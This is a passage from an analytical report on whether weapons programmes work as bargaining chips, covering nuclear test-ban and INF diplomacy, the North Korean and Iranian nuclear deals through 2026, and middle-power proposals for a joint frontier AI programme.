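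The talks stalled over inspections of suspicious tremors. The Americans at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory. They later thought eight to ten would be enough to deter cheating, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would go no higher than three.

Many commentators credit Macmillan with a crucial part in what followed. He and Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in 1963. In June, Macmillan told the Commons that this correspondence had led to an agreement to send envoys to Moscow (Hansard, 1963). Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University the same month also helped, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Macmillan may well have made a treaty more likely, but his contribution is hard to separate from Kennedy's.

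Macmillan had much less influence on what the treaty said. His envoy, Lord Hailsham, questioned the draft that the American envoy, Averell Harriman, insisted on presenting in Moscow. But Hailsham admitted that his instructions were to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. The United States had been proposing such a ban since 1959.

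On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. Harriman and Hailsham replied that both governments would prefer a complete ban but would accept the partial one, according to Harriman's report, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* reports that Duncan Wilson, a British official, later called Harriman "master of the discussions" and said that the strength of his team had stunned London. Wilson was speaking to Harriman's colleagues and may have been polite, but his account fits Hailsham's instructions.

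The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and all three gave up atmospheric tests. Burr and Montford call the end of the superpowers' atmospheric tests a major public health success, but they also argue that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. Britain's existing weapons were never part of the bargain.

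### Whether to count British and French missiles

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to bring British and French nuclear weapons into the INF talks. Leonid Brezhnev told the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt that negotiations should cover them, according to a document published by the Wilson Center. On 21 December 1982 his successor, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, the number of British and French missiles, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. At three warheads each, the remaining SS-20s would have carried about 486 warheads, while NATO would have given up its new American missiles.

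Andropov later offered to count warheads instead. Time's *Concession or Propaganda?* asked whether he was trying to stop Britain and France from modernising their forces. Under his proposal, every warhead either country added would have entitled the Soviets to another, and NATO governments would have argued over each new British or French missile.

The Soviet comparison had weaknesses. Time magazine pointed out that it gave Britain's ageing Vulcan bombers the same weight as the modern Soviet Backfire, and treated French land-based missiles as equal to the SS-20, which had three times the warheads and almost twice the range.

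The British case had weaknesses too. London argued that Polaris was a strategic weapon, so it did not belong in talks on medium-range ones, although its range was intermediate. Michael Quinlan, the Ministry of Defence's leading thinker on deterrence, admitted in July 1981 that Britain's interest in excluding it was "perhaps rather stronger than our logical case for it", according to British files quoted in Barton's *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*. The day after Andropov's speech, the Labour politician Denis Healey asked the Foreign Secretary how he could leave the British and French forces out of the "overall balance of security" (Hansard, 1982).

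Margaret Thatcher wrote to Andropov in 1983 that British strategic forces could have "no place" in the Geneva talks, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files*. She added that NATO could halt or reverse its deployment of American missiles whenever the two sides reached a satisfactory agreement.

President François Mitterrand's objection was mainly about independence. France had decided to leave NATO's integrated military command in 1966, and adding its missiles to the alliance's total would have been a form of integration, according to the European history archive CVCE. According to Wenkel's *Resuming European Détente and European Integration*, Mitterrand told the Soviet ambassador in June 1983 that the French force was strategic and "our ultimate means of honor and defence". He complained that Moscow badly misunderstood him.

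Even though Britain and France refused to include their missiles, the Americans could still have let the Soviets keep extra SS-20s as compensation, which some leading West German Social Democrats favoured. Britain therefore needed a promise from Washington. In September 1981 Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department assured the allies that the United States would neither include the two forces nor compensate the Soviets for them. Barton argues that in return Britain publicly supported the zero option. Thatcher welcomed Reagan's proposal within hours, although the Foreign Office had learned only that day that he had chosen it. French diplomats similarly expected West Germany to oppose counting French weapons in return for France's support for NATO's new missiles.

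The Soviets were more flexible about counting the British and French forces than they had seemed. On 12 November 1983, with the first cruise missiles about to reach Britain, Yuli Kvitsinsky telephoned Paul Nitze and asked to meet. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, he said the next day that if Washington proposed cancelling all 572 missiles in return for an equal Soviet reduction, Moscow would accept and would set aside the British and French forces for the time being. Nitze replied that Washington would not adopt a Soviet proposal as its own. Counting the two forces had complicated the talks, but by then Moscow cared more about keeping the American missiles out.

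Gorbachev revived the demand in 1985 and suggested direct talks with Britain. His abolition plan of January 1986 appeared to drop it, but would have barred the United States from transferring strategic or medium-range missiles to other countries. British officials thought this would cover the Trident missiles Britain was buying. After the Reykjavik summit that October, Reagan told Thatcher that Gorbachev seemed to accept that the INF talks could not include the British and French forces. Britain and France had made no cuts in return.

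Reykjavik also alarmed Thatcher because Reagan had come close to agreeing to abolish all ballistic missiles by 2000, and possibly all nuclear weapons within ten years. Either would have threatened Trident more directly than anything Andropov had proposed. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, thought the ten-year proposal would be devastating, and wrote that he was tempted to "thank God for the Russians" for turning it down. Thatcher agreed to the removal of all medium-range missiles from Europe only after she flew to Washington in November and secured a public assurance that the United States would still supply Trident.

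### France's last tests

France refused to sign the 1963 test ban and kept testing above ground until 1974. The official French count is 210 tests between 1960 and 1996, according to *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an exhibition by the CEA, the atomic energy commission that looks after the country's warheads.

On 8 April 1992 Mitterrand suspended that year's tests and wrote to the leaders of the other four recognised nuclear powers, proposing that they stop too. He told President George H. W. Bush that he might reverse the decision if others did not follow. This was the closest either Britain or France came to an offer to stop, although it covered only testing and set no deadline. Moscow had already suspended its tests six months earlier, and the United States and Britain stopped later in 1992.

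A French diplomatic telegram of July 1993 said that the only justification for a permanent ban on nuclear tests was to prevent "threshold" countries from getting nuclear weapons. France was more interested in limiting states that might build a bomb than in limiting the United States and Russia, which had the largest arsenals.

In June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would conduct up to eight more tests and then sign the treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia were still observing their moratoria, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that China was the only other major power still testing. France resumed testing even though Mitterrand's example had mostly worked.

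Chirac's pledge to sign helped the treaty talks. On 10 August the French ambassador to the Geneva talks promised that France's current test series would be its last and backed a ban on all nuclear explosions, including the low-yield tests that some governments wanted to keep. The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last* reported that the announcement seemed to boost the negotiations, and that Australia, which had led the opposition to the tests, welcomed it.

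But the programme looks much more like one that France completed than one that it traded away. Chirac named no concession that would have led him to cancel the series. He said that France needed the tests before it could rely on computer simulation, for which the atomic energy commission had been preparing since 1991. After the sixth test, in January 1996, Chirac announced that the series was over. The defence minister said that all six tests had been "particularly successful scientifically" and that simulation would begin within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*.

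Protest may explain why Chirac gave up the last two tests. The CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the test ban, recalls a boycott of French goods, and The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* cited analysts who thought the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain. If so, public anger prevented two tests without any rival government making a concession in return.

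France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened, and had dismantled its Pacific test centre by August 1998. France says it is still the only recognised nuclear power to have dismantled all its test facilities. Dismantling them made its promise not to test more believable than Mitterrand's moratorium, which his successor had ended with an announcement. France also gave up less by doing so than a country without a simulation programme would have. The treaty has still not entered into force, because by early 2026 only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it had done so. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

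### What the arsenals were worth in negotiations

Neither Britain nor France ever offered its arsenal in exchange for limits on the superpowers. Mitterrand came closest in 1983, when he told the United Nations the conditions on which France would join the disarmament process, but he did not offer to give up particular weapons for particular limits. In 1986 Nitze suggested that both countries could join multilateral talks once the superpowers had halved their strategic arsenals. This depended on cuts by the two states that Britain and France could least influence, and both governments strongly opposed the idea.

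In the terms of the worked example, Britain and France both preferred finishing to mutual limits, so neither could make a sincere offer. Thatcher told Reagan that NATO needed nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union had far larger conventional forces, and halving the superpowers' missiles would not have changed that imbalance. The French worried more about missile defence, and one of Mitterrand's advisers warned in 1985 that a Soviet shield would make the French force obsolete. The owners of a joint AI programme might likewise come to value it more than the limits it was meant to win, if it gave them systems they could not otherwise obtain.

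Owning nuclear weapons brought Britain lasting access to American weapons. It also gave Britain and France a veto over cuts to their own forces, but not over what the superpowers agreed between themselves. West Germany had no nuclear weapons but was due to host more of the American missiles than any other country, and it seems to have influenced the INF talks at least as much as Britain did. Barton credits quiet British lobbying with helping to persuade Reagan to move beyond the zero option in March 1983, but finds that Chancellor Helmut Kohl's views influenced the timing most.

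## North Korea and Iran: nuclear programmes halted for a price

North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 bargained with unfinished nuclear programmes, whereas Britain and France had finished their weapons and then refused to bargain with them. In both the North Korean and Iranian cases, a much stronger adversary agreed to concessions in return for a halt. Neither North Korea nor Iran seems to have started its programme in order to bargain with it.

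### Volpe's middle zone

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is separated from spent reactor fuel by reprocessing. Making this fissile material is the hardest part of building a weapon. The same plants can also make fuel for civilian reactors, so a government can come close to a bomb without announcing that it wants one.

In *Threatening Proliferation*, the political scientist Tristan Volpe (2018) studies how weaker states exploit this position. He begins with a 1975 assessment by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of American allies that had hinted they might build nuclear weapons. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had wanted military help and defence commitments from Washington, and Japan had wanted Okinawa back. The CIA expected such cases to become more common. Volpe's later examples include Pakistan, Libya and Saudi Arabia as well as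 North Korea and Iran.

The threat to build a bomb works because even a few bombs would let a weak state offset a strong one's conventional forces, and an ally with a bomb might draw its protector into a local war. Washington may prefer to make concessions if it believes the other government would then remain without nuclear weapons.

A country with too little nuclear capability has little leverage because it is years from a bomb, so the United States can wait or put pressure on its suppliers. Volpe argues that too much capability also weakens a country's position, because a state with large, working plants must do more to convince others that it has given up, and a mature programme is harder to reverse. This is the assurance dilemma again, and past a certain point each new plant makes it worse. He concludes that leverage is greatest in a "Goldilocks zone", which a state enters when it first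 becomes able to make fissile material. In an interview, the NPS Foundation's *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, he compares the relationship between capability and leverage to an upside-down U.

Volpe writes that countries do not invest in expensive nuclear projects "simply to accumulate negotiating chips", and that some come to the table because of sanctions, technical problems or the fear of attack. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators said that Iran set out in 2003, after its secret nuclear work was exposed, to turn threats into opportunities. Many of the programmes used as bargaining chips were therefore already in trouble, and whatever a state gained by halting one has to be weighed against the losses that trouble had caused.

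### The Agreed Framework of 1994

In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had promised not to develop nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. At Yongbyon it had a small working reactor and a partly built reprocessing plant, and it was building a larger reactor there and a still larger one at Taechon. The CIA thought North Korea might already have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs. That puts the country close to the start of Volpe's zone.

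The United States seriously considered using force against North Korea in 1994, according to GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework*. A strike would have risked a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes its terms and what became of them.

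| Promise | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactor and reprocessing plant and stops building the two larger reactors | Kept for eight years, then abandoned |
| North Korea seals its spent fuel in containers and later sends it abroad | Sealing finished in April 2000; fuel still in the country |
| North Korea opens everything to inspectors once much of the reactor project is complete | Project never got that far |
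| United States arranges two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, the first by 2003 | First concrete poured in August 2002 |
| United States arranges 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor is ready | Deliveries often late, then suspended |
| Both move towards normal relations | Some American sanctions eased in June 2000; no ambassadors |

Light-water reactors are harder to use for making weapons material than the ones North Korea was giving up, and the oil was meant to replace the power it would lose. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), handled the reactors and the oil. South Korea and Japan took on almost all of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion.

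Each side put off its biggest step until the other had moved. North Korea did not have to dismantle its old reactors until shortly before the second new one was complete, or accept full inspections until shortly before the key nuclear parts arrived. Until it accepted full inspections, inspectors could watch the frozen sites but had no general right to look elsewhere. They expected to need three or four years to work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

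### Late oil and unbuilt reactors

The American side fell behind early. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told Congress in 1995 that he expected the annual cost to be $20–30 million because he thought other countries would pay for much of the oil, but they mostly did not. By July 1998, almost nine months into the delivery year, KEDO had shipped 152,000 of the 500,000 tonnes. The senator who chaired the hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998) put its debt at $47 million, while an official put it at $38 million.

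North Korea had started maintenance work on the reprocessing plant and was warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences. Senator John Kerry called it "just downright dangerous" for Congress to hold up the money. The freeze survived, and the official told the senators that Yongbyon remained shut and under international seal.

Manyin and Nikitin (2010) count $403.7 million in American payments through KEDO between 1995 and 2003 in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*. Annual payments rose from $22 million in 1996 to $90.5 million in 2002. From 1998, Congress released the money only if the president certified progress in nuclear and missile talks, so payment for the existing freeze then depended on further concessions.

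Construction of the reactors was further behind schedule than the oil deliveries. North Korea's test of a long-range missile in 1998 strained relations and slowed the work. KEDO broke ground only in August 2001. In June 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that most estimates put completion "well beyond 2010".

### The collapse in 2002 and the test in 2006

In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was seeking the technology to enrich uranium, which offered a route to a bomb that did not need the frozen plants. Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted this at a meeting on 4 October. North Korea denied having said so, though the Arms Control Association writes that the country later acknowledged such a programme. If the American account is right, North Korea was preparing to bypass the halt while being compensated for it.

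Some officials in President George W. Bush's administration had already wanted to end the agreement. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later wrote that the intelligence "was the hammer I had been looking for". Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" that January. A leaked Pentagon review also listed it as a possible target for American nuclear weapons, although the Agreed Framework had required Washington to give formal assurances against nuclear attack. In *Strategic Mistake*, Joseph blames the administration's wider distaste for negotiating with tyrannical governments.

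KEDO's board decided in November to stop the oil shipments starting in December. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of that month, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and restarted Yongbyon. KEDO abandoned the reactors on 31 May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

North Korea then accepted payment a second time to halt part of the same programme. From 2007 the United States and others sent fuel oil while North Korea shut and began to disable the plants at Yongbyon. The United States spent $146 million on oil and $20 million on the disabling work. No one offered new reactors on the scale of 1994, and the arrangement lasted less than two years. North Korea launched a long-range missile in April 2009, left the talks after the Security Council condemned the launch, and tested a second nuclear device in May. Volpe's theory would predict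 a smaller payment for a shorter halt once a country has tested a bomb, though both sides' memory of the failed 1994 deal may also have played a part.

### Iran's agreement of 2015

Iran first tried to trade a halt in enrichment for concessions between 2003 and 2005, when it had only a small pilot plant. It suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, but the talks produced no lasting agreement because Iran insisted on its right to enrich and the Western governments wanted enrichment to end. Iran then resumed work and expanded its programme.

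By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is in the early stages. Iran had reached 20 percent. It stopped there under an interim agreement, and on 14 July 2015 it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

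| | Before the talks | Limit agreed in 2015 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Estimated time to make material for one bomb | 2–3 months | About a year | About 10 years |

Iran shipped about 11,000 kilograms of enriched uranium material to Russia and poured concrete into the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the enrichment plants continuously. It was also to spend 20 years monitoring the workshops that made centrifuge parts and 25 years monitoring the uranium supply. If inspectors suspected secret work elsewhere, Iran had at most 24 days to resolve a dispute over access.

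In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the cuts. The United Nations and the European Union then lifted their main nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped punishing foreign companies for most trade with Iran. Iran could sell oil to Europe again and recover money frozen abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of that money. Any of the other signatories could bring back the United Nations sanctions if Iran cheated.

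This record fits Volpe's theory only in part. Iran got far more with 19,000 centrifuges than it had with a pilot plant, including acceptance of the enrichment that the Europeans had resisted a decade earlier. That suggests that the best time to make a deal can come well after a state first learns to make fissile material. The removals, the concrete and the inspections do match the "greater lengths" that he says an advanced programme has to go to. Iran also made its deal after a decade of sanctions. A European oil embargo and American pressure on buyers had cut its crude exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013, so much of what it gained in 2016 was the return of its own money and customers.

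### From withdrawal to war

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. His main complaints were that the limits would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits.

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about another year, while European governments tried and mostly failed to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and went to 60 percent that April, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that Iran blamed on Israel. Talks with President Joe Biden's administration failed, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal, which Biden had no power to give.

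New talks were under way in June 2025 when Israel attacked Iran. The United States joined nine days later, bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting lasted twelve days. In its last estimate, for 13 June, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size, composition or location of that stock. Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions in September 2025 through the procedure agreed ten years earlier.

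On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and struck more nuclear sites, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) recounts. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. Shortly before the memorandum, The Week's *Iran, US on the brink of peace deal but hurdles remain* (2026) described the terms as a 60-day truce followed by talks on nuclear limits in exchange for gradual relief from sanctions and access to frozen money, the same exchange as in the first agreement eleven years earlier.

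The memorandum soon collapsed over the strait. The blockade that Washington had lifted in June resumed on 14 July, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). By late August Trump had lost interest in the original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Qatar was still passing messages at the start of December, however.

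Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, according to the Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is negotiable but will not leave the country. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has also refused to send it abroad.

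The inspectors have still not returned to the main sites. In September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council over Chinese and Russian objections, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* in the newsletter Savage Minds. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied in late November that the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks.

On 4 December 2026 Iran declared that its seven conditions for reopening the strait allowed "no exceptions". They include an end to the blockade and to sanctions, with nuclear talks to follow. Trump has repeatedly said he no longer needs a deal because the blockade is enough. He also said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel has a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iran now bargains mainly with the strait, which it can close and reopen, and leaves its nuclear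 programme for later talks.

The blockade has had substantial drawbacks as an alternative to an agreement. Inflation in Iran reached 89 percent in October, but ships are still coming under attack and oil costs over 30 percent more than before the war.

### What the stronger side paid with

North Korea halted its nuclear programme in exchange for energy and better relations, and Iran halted its programme in exchange for trade and money. Neither agreement limited American weapons. The allies' demands in the CIA's 1975 assessment did not concern American forces either, except for Japan's claim to Okinawa, where the United States had bases and kept them.

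Washington could provide energy aid and sanctions relief with little effect on its own military strength. Its payments to KEDO averaged about $50 million a year, a tiny fraction of the American defence budget, and sanctions relief mostly meant no longer enforcing restrictions. A state seeking limits on another's weapons will first offer what it can most easily give, and a state short of fuel or cash will be tempted to accept.

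North Korea did obtain some restraint on American military activity. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and the two countries cancelled their largest joint exercise the following year, shortly before North Korea accepted inspections. But the withdrawal was part of a worldwide removal of short-range nuclear weapons that President George H. W. Bush undertook mainly with Moscow in mind. The 1994 promise not to threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons concerned how the United States would use its arsenal, and the Pentagon's 2002 review showed that the promise did little to constrain planners.

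The North Korean and Iranian governments put their own survival and economies first, so they never seriously tested whether halting their nuclear programmes could win limits on a superpower's forces. Their record shows only that the stronger side could offer other things they wanted more.

### The reply that the halts worked

Defenders of these agreements can point out that they worked as intended for years. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea who had helped to negotiate it, judged in 2003 that without it North Korea might have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. He had an interest in defending his work, and his figure must depend on North Korea finishing both larger reactors and running them well. But preventing even a tenth of that number would have been a large gain for $404 million and some unfinished construction.

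The United States, the stronger side, also broke its word, and in Iran's case it did so first, in 2018. Volpe's theory is mostly about whether the weaker state can make a believable promise, and Iran could, at least while inspectors were present. Araghchi now asks what the point would be of "reaching an agreement today if it is violated two months later". He says fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement.

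Some concessions were also easier to reverse than others. Trump restored the sanctions with an order, while Iran needed years to rebuild the uranium stock it had shipped abroad. North Korea had kept its plants intact and its spent fuel at home, so it could restart within weeks after oil deliveries stopped. Both cases give a country negotiating a halt good reason to keep its programme easy to restart, but the other side would trust that kind of halt less.

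### Sanctions, sabotage and bombs

To bargain over a nuclear programme, a government has to let the other side know roughly what the programme can make, and after a deal the other side wants inspectors to confirm that the work has stopped. The same information can be used to target sanctions or bombs. The sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 had been under IAEA safeguards. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, protested at its demand for "detailed information about our materials and sites" from a country that was being bombed. He had an obvious interest in refusing, but any government asked to open its sites to a hostile power's allies would understand the objection.

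Secrecy did not solve the problem either. A hidden plant gives a state no bargaining power while it stays hidden, and its discovery does great damage, as with North Korea's enrichment work in 2002 and Iran's Fordow plant in 2009. Building underground gives some protection but looks like concealment. According to JNS's *Iran*, Eslami insists that Iran built underground to protect its sites from attack. The strikes make that believable, but Iran may also have wanted to hide the sites.

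The attacks on Iran destroyed much of its known enrichment capacity, but they also left the IAEA unable to account for its enriched uranium. An Iranian promise to stop enrichment is now harder to check than it was in 2015, so Washington asks for more than it accepted then. Sabotage had already led Iran to begin enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. Force can destroy a bargaining chip without producing an agreement, and it can make a later agreement harder to reach.

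North Korea escaped attack in 1994 largely because its artillery could reach Seoul and 37,000 American troops were stationed in the South. Its reactors had little to do with it. Iran had relied for deterrence on missiles and allied armed groups, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, which Israel badly weakened in 2024. Iran was bombed in June 2025, although its nuclear programme was much larger than North Korea's had been when Washington decided to talk.

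## Middle-power plans for frontier AI and the supply chains behind them

North Korea and Iran bargained with nuclear plants that were already at least partly built. Middle powers have no frontier AI programme to bargain with yet, but several people have drawn up plans for one. The most detailed plan followed a June 2026 order from the US government requiring Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts.

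Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, initially advised middle powers against building their own frontier models. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he told governments to stay out of a race they couldn't win and to control something that AI companies and their customers would need, such as chip equipment, robots or factories. In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), he argued that America's allies had lost access to frontier AI as collateral damage of US domestic policy. He concluded that if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive advantage and Washington can't be relied on to share them, middle powers would need a frontier system of their own, however much it cost.

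### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. His estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly that.

| Item | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Political package to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
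| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and new generation | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

Blackwell is a recent generation of chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Three million of them would draw 5–6 gigawatts, about the output of five or six nuclear reactors. Leicht arrived at three million by assuming the project would need about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would serve far fewer customers than that developer but would have to spend more on research to catch up.

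He warns that his chip and data centre figures might be "off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. His electricity figure looks low, because the $3 billion he budgets for power would run five gigawatts of data centres for only about a year at $70 a megawatt-hour.

Staffing would be expensive because the project could not offer recruits shares in a company likely to rise sharply in value. Leicht imagines about seven founders sharing $2.5 billion, 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year each, and a technical staff of about 3,000. He adds at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving American companies. Most recruits would have to come from those companies, because they would bring the unpublished methods with them. Leicht calls this "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and he expects it to get harder as the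 companies become more secretive.

He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia would join at short notice. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably take part, because they depend heavily on American security guarantees. He expects Washington to draw members away one at a time. For example, it could offer Britain large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and he isn't sure Britain would refuse.

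If things went well, the project would produce a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and a frontier model about two years after launch. Leicht says a frontier model only "helps for about three months" before others overtake it. For the project to remain a bargaining chip, rivals would have to believe that the coalition would keep paying for new models long after the first, whereas a finished battleship remained a threat for decades.

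Leicht says readers can take the essay as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum showing that the idea would never work. He seems to lean towards the latter. Near the end he writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because treasuries would have to spend hundreds of billions on a technical bet they still consider speculative. He has since estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price.

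By October he had returned to something closer to his earlier advice, proposing that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. The economist Cristina Caffarra attacked this proposal in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that it would lead to further capture by American companies.

### What the other plans are for

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more hopeful plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that middle powers pool their compute, researchers and data, much as European governments pooled resources to build aircraft through Airbus and study particle physics at CERN. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

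Their plan looks much cheaper than Leicht's, mostly because it includes fewer costs. They project that one leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and one leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, but the memo notes that leading laboratories may pay for several of each in a year. The plan also leaves out salaries on the scale Leicht expects and has no political package. It relies on members finding cheaper methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did when they came fairly close to the frontier.

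The memo treats it as encouraging that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone from those countries who now works in California, so it shows how many people the partnership could try to recruit but gives little indication of how many would come.

The purpose of the partnership is sovereignty. Members would have AI that no foreign government could cut off, and their industries would get cheap access to it. They would also have more influence in negotiations, so they could help write the rules for AI and prevent the United States or China from setting them alone.

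Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a more modest proposal in September 2026. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other places where it matters who controls the system, rather than try to match the United States or China. They would share compute and large training runs, and leave applications to national governments and companies. This would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It wants governments to make up some of the difference as customers, since public authorities in the EU already buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year.

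A British writer for Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers not to develop frontier AI, because it "seems very hard for them to catch up with the US". The writer recommends using America's need for allies against China as leverage. Middle powers could host American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models, and keep open the option of selling chips and chip equipment to China instead. If the United States still seemed to be heading for global dominance, they should demand a pause or slowdown. They should also demand that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at almost everything) be built to refuse to help crush them.

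This plan is the only one of the four that aims to secure a limit on a leading AI power, and the only one that involves no rival programme. The writer doubts that demanding a pause will work, since Washington may refuse, and sees a pause as a stopgap even if Washington agrees.

### No plan includes an offer to stop

None of these plans has the coalition offer to halt its programme if the United States and China accept limits. Leicht's project has to reach the frontier and stay there, because a coalition without its own frontier model would be back where it started. Brookings wants middle powers to have bargaining power so that they can keep a choice of suppliers. The Oxford memo comes closest, saying that frontier models would be "valuable cards" in future negotiations over AI. But the memo expects members to keep the models, as Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons, and to gain influence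 from having them.

Leicht's ideas about slowing AI down are separate from the project. According to *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August 2026 ChinaTalk interview, he thinks a pause in AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

Governments haven't made such an offer either. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes their joint statement as just a call to action. In November, Canada signed a French-led declaration on AI safety alongside Norway, the Netherlands and several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a law professor who thinks the declaration won't work without regulators to follow it up.

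The gap also appears in research funding. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million in total, lists "building leverage" and "using leverage to make AI safer" as separate subjects that need work.

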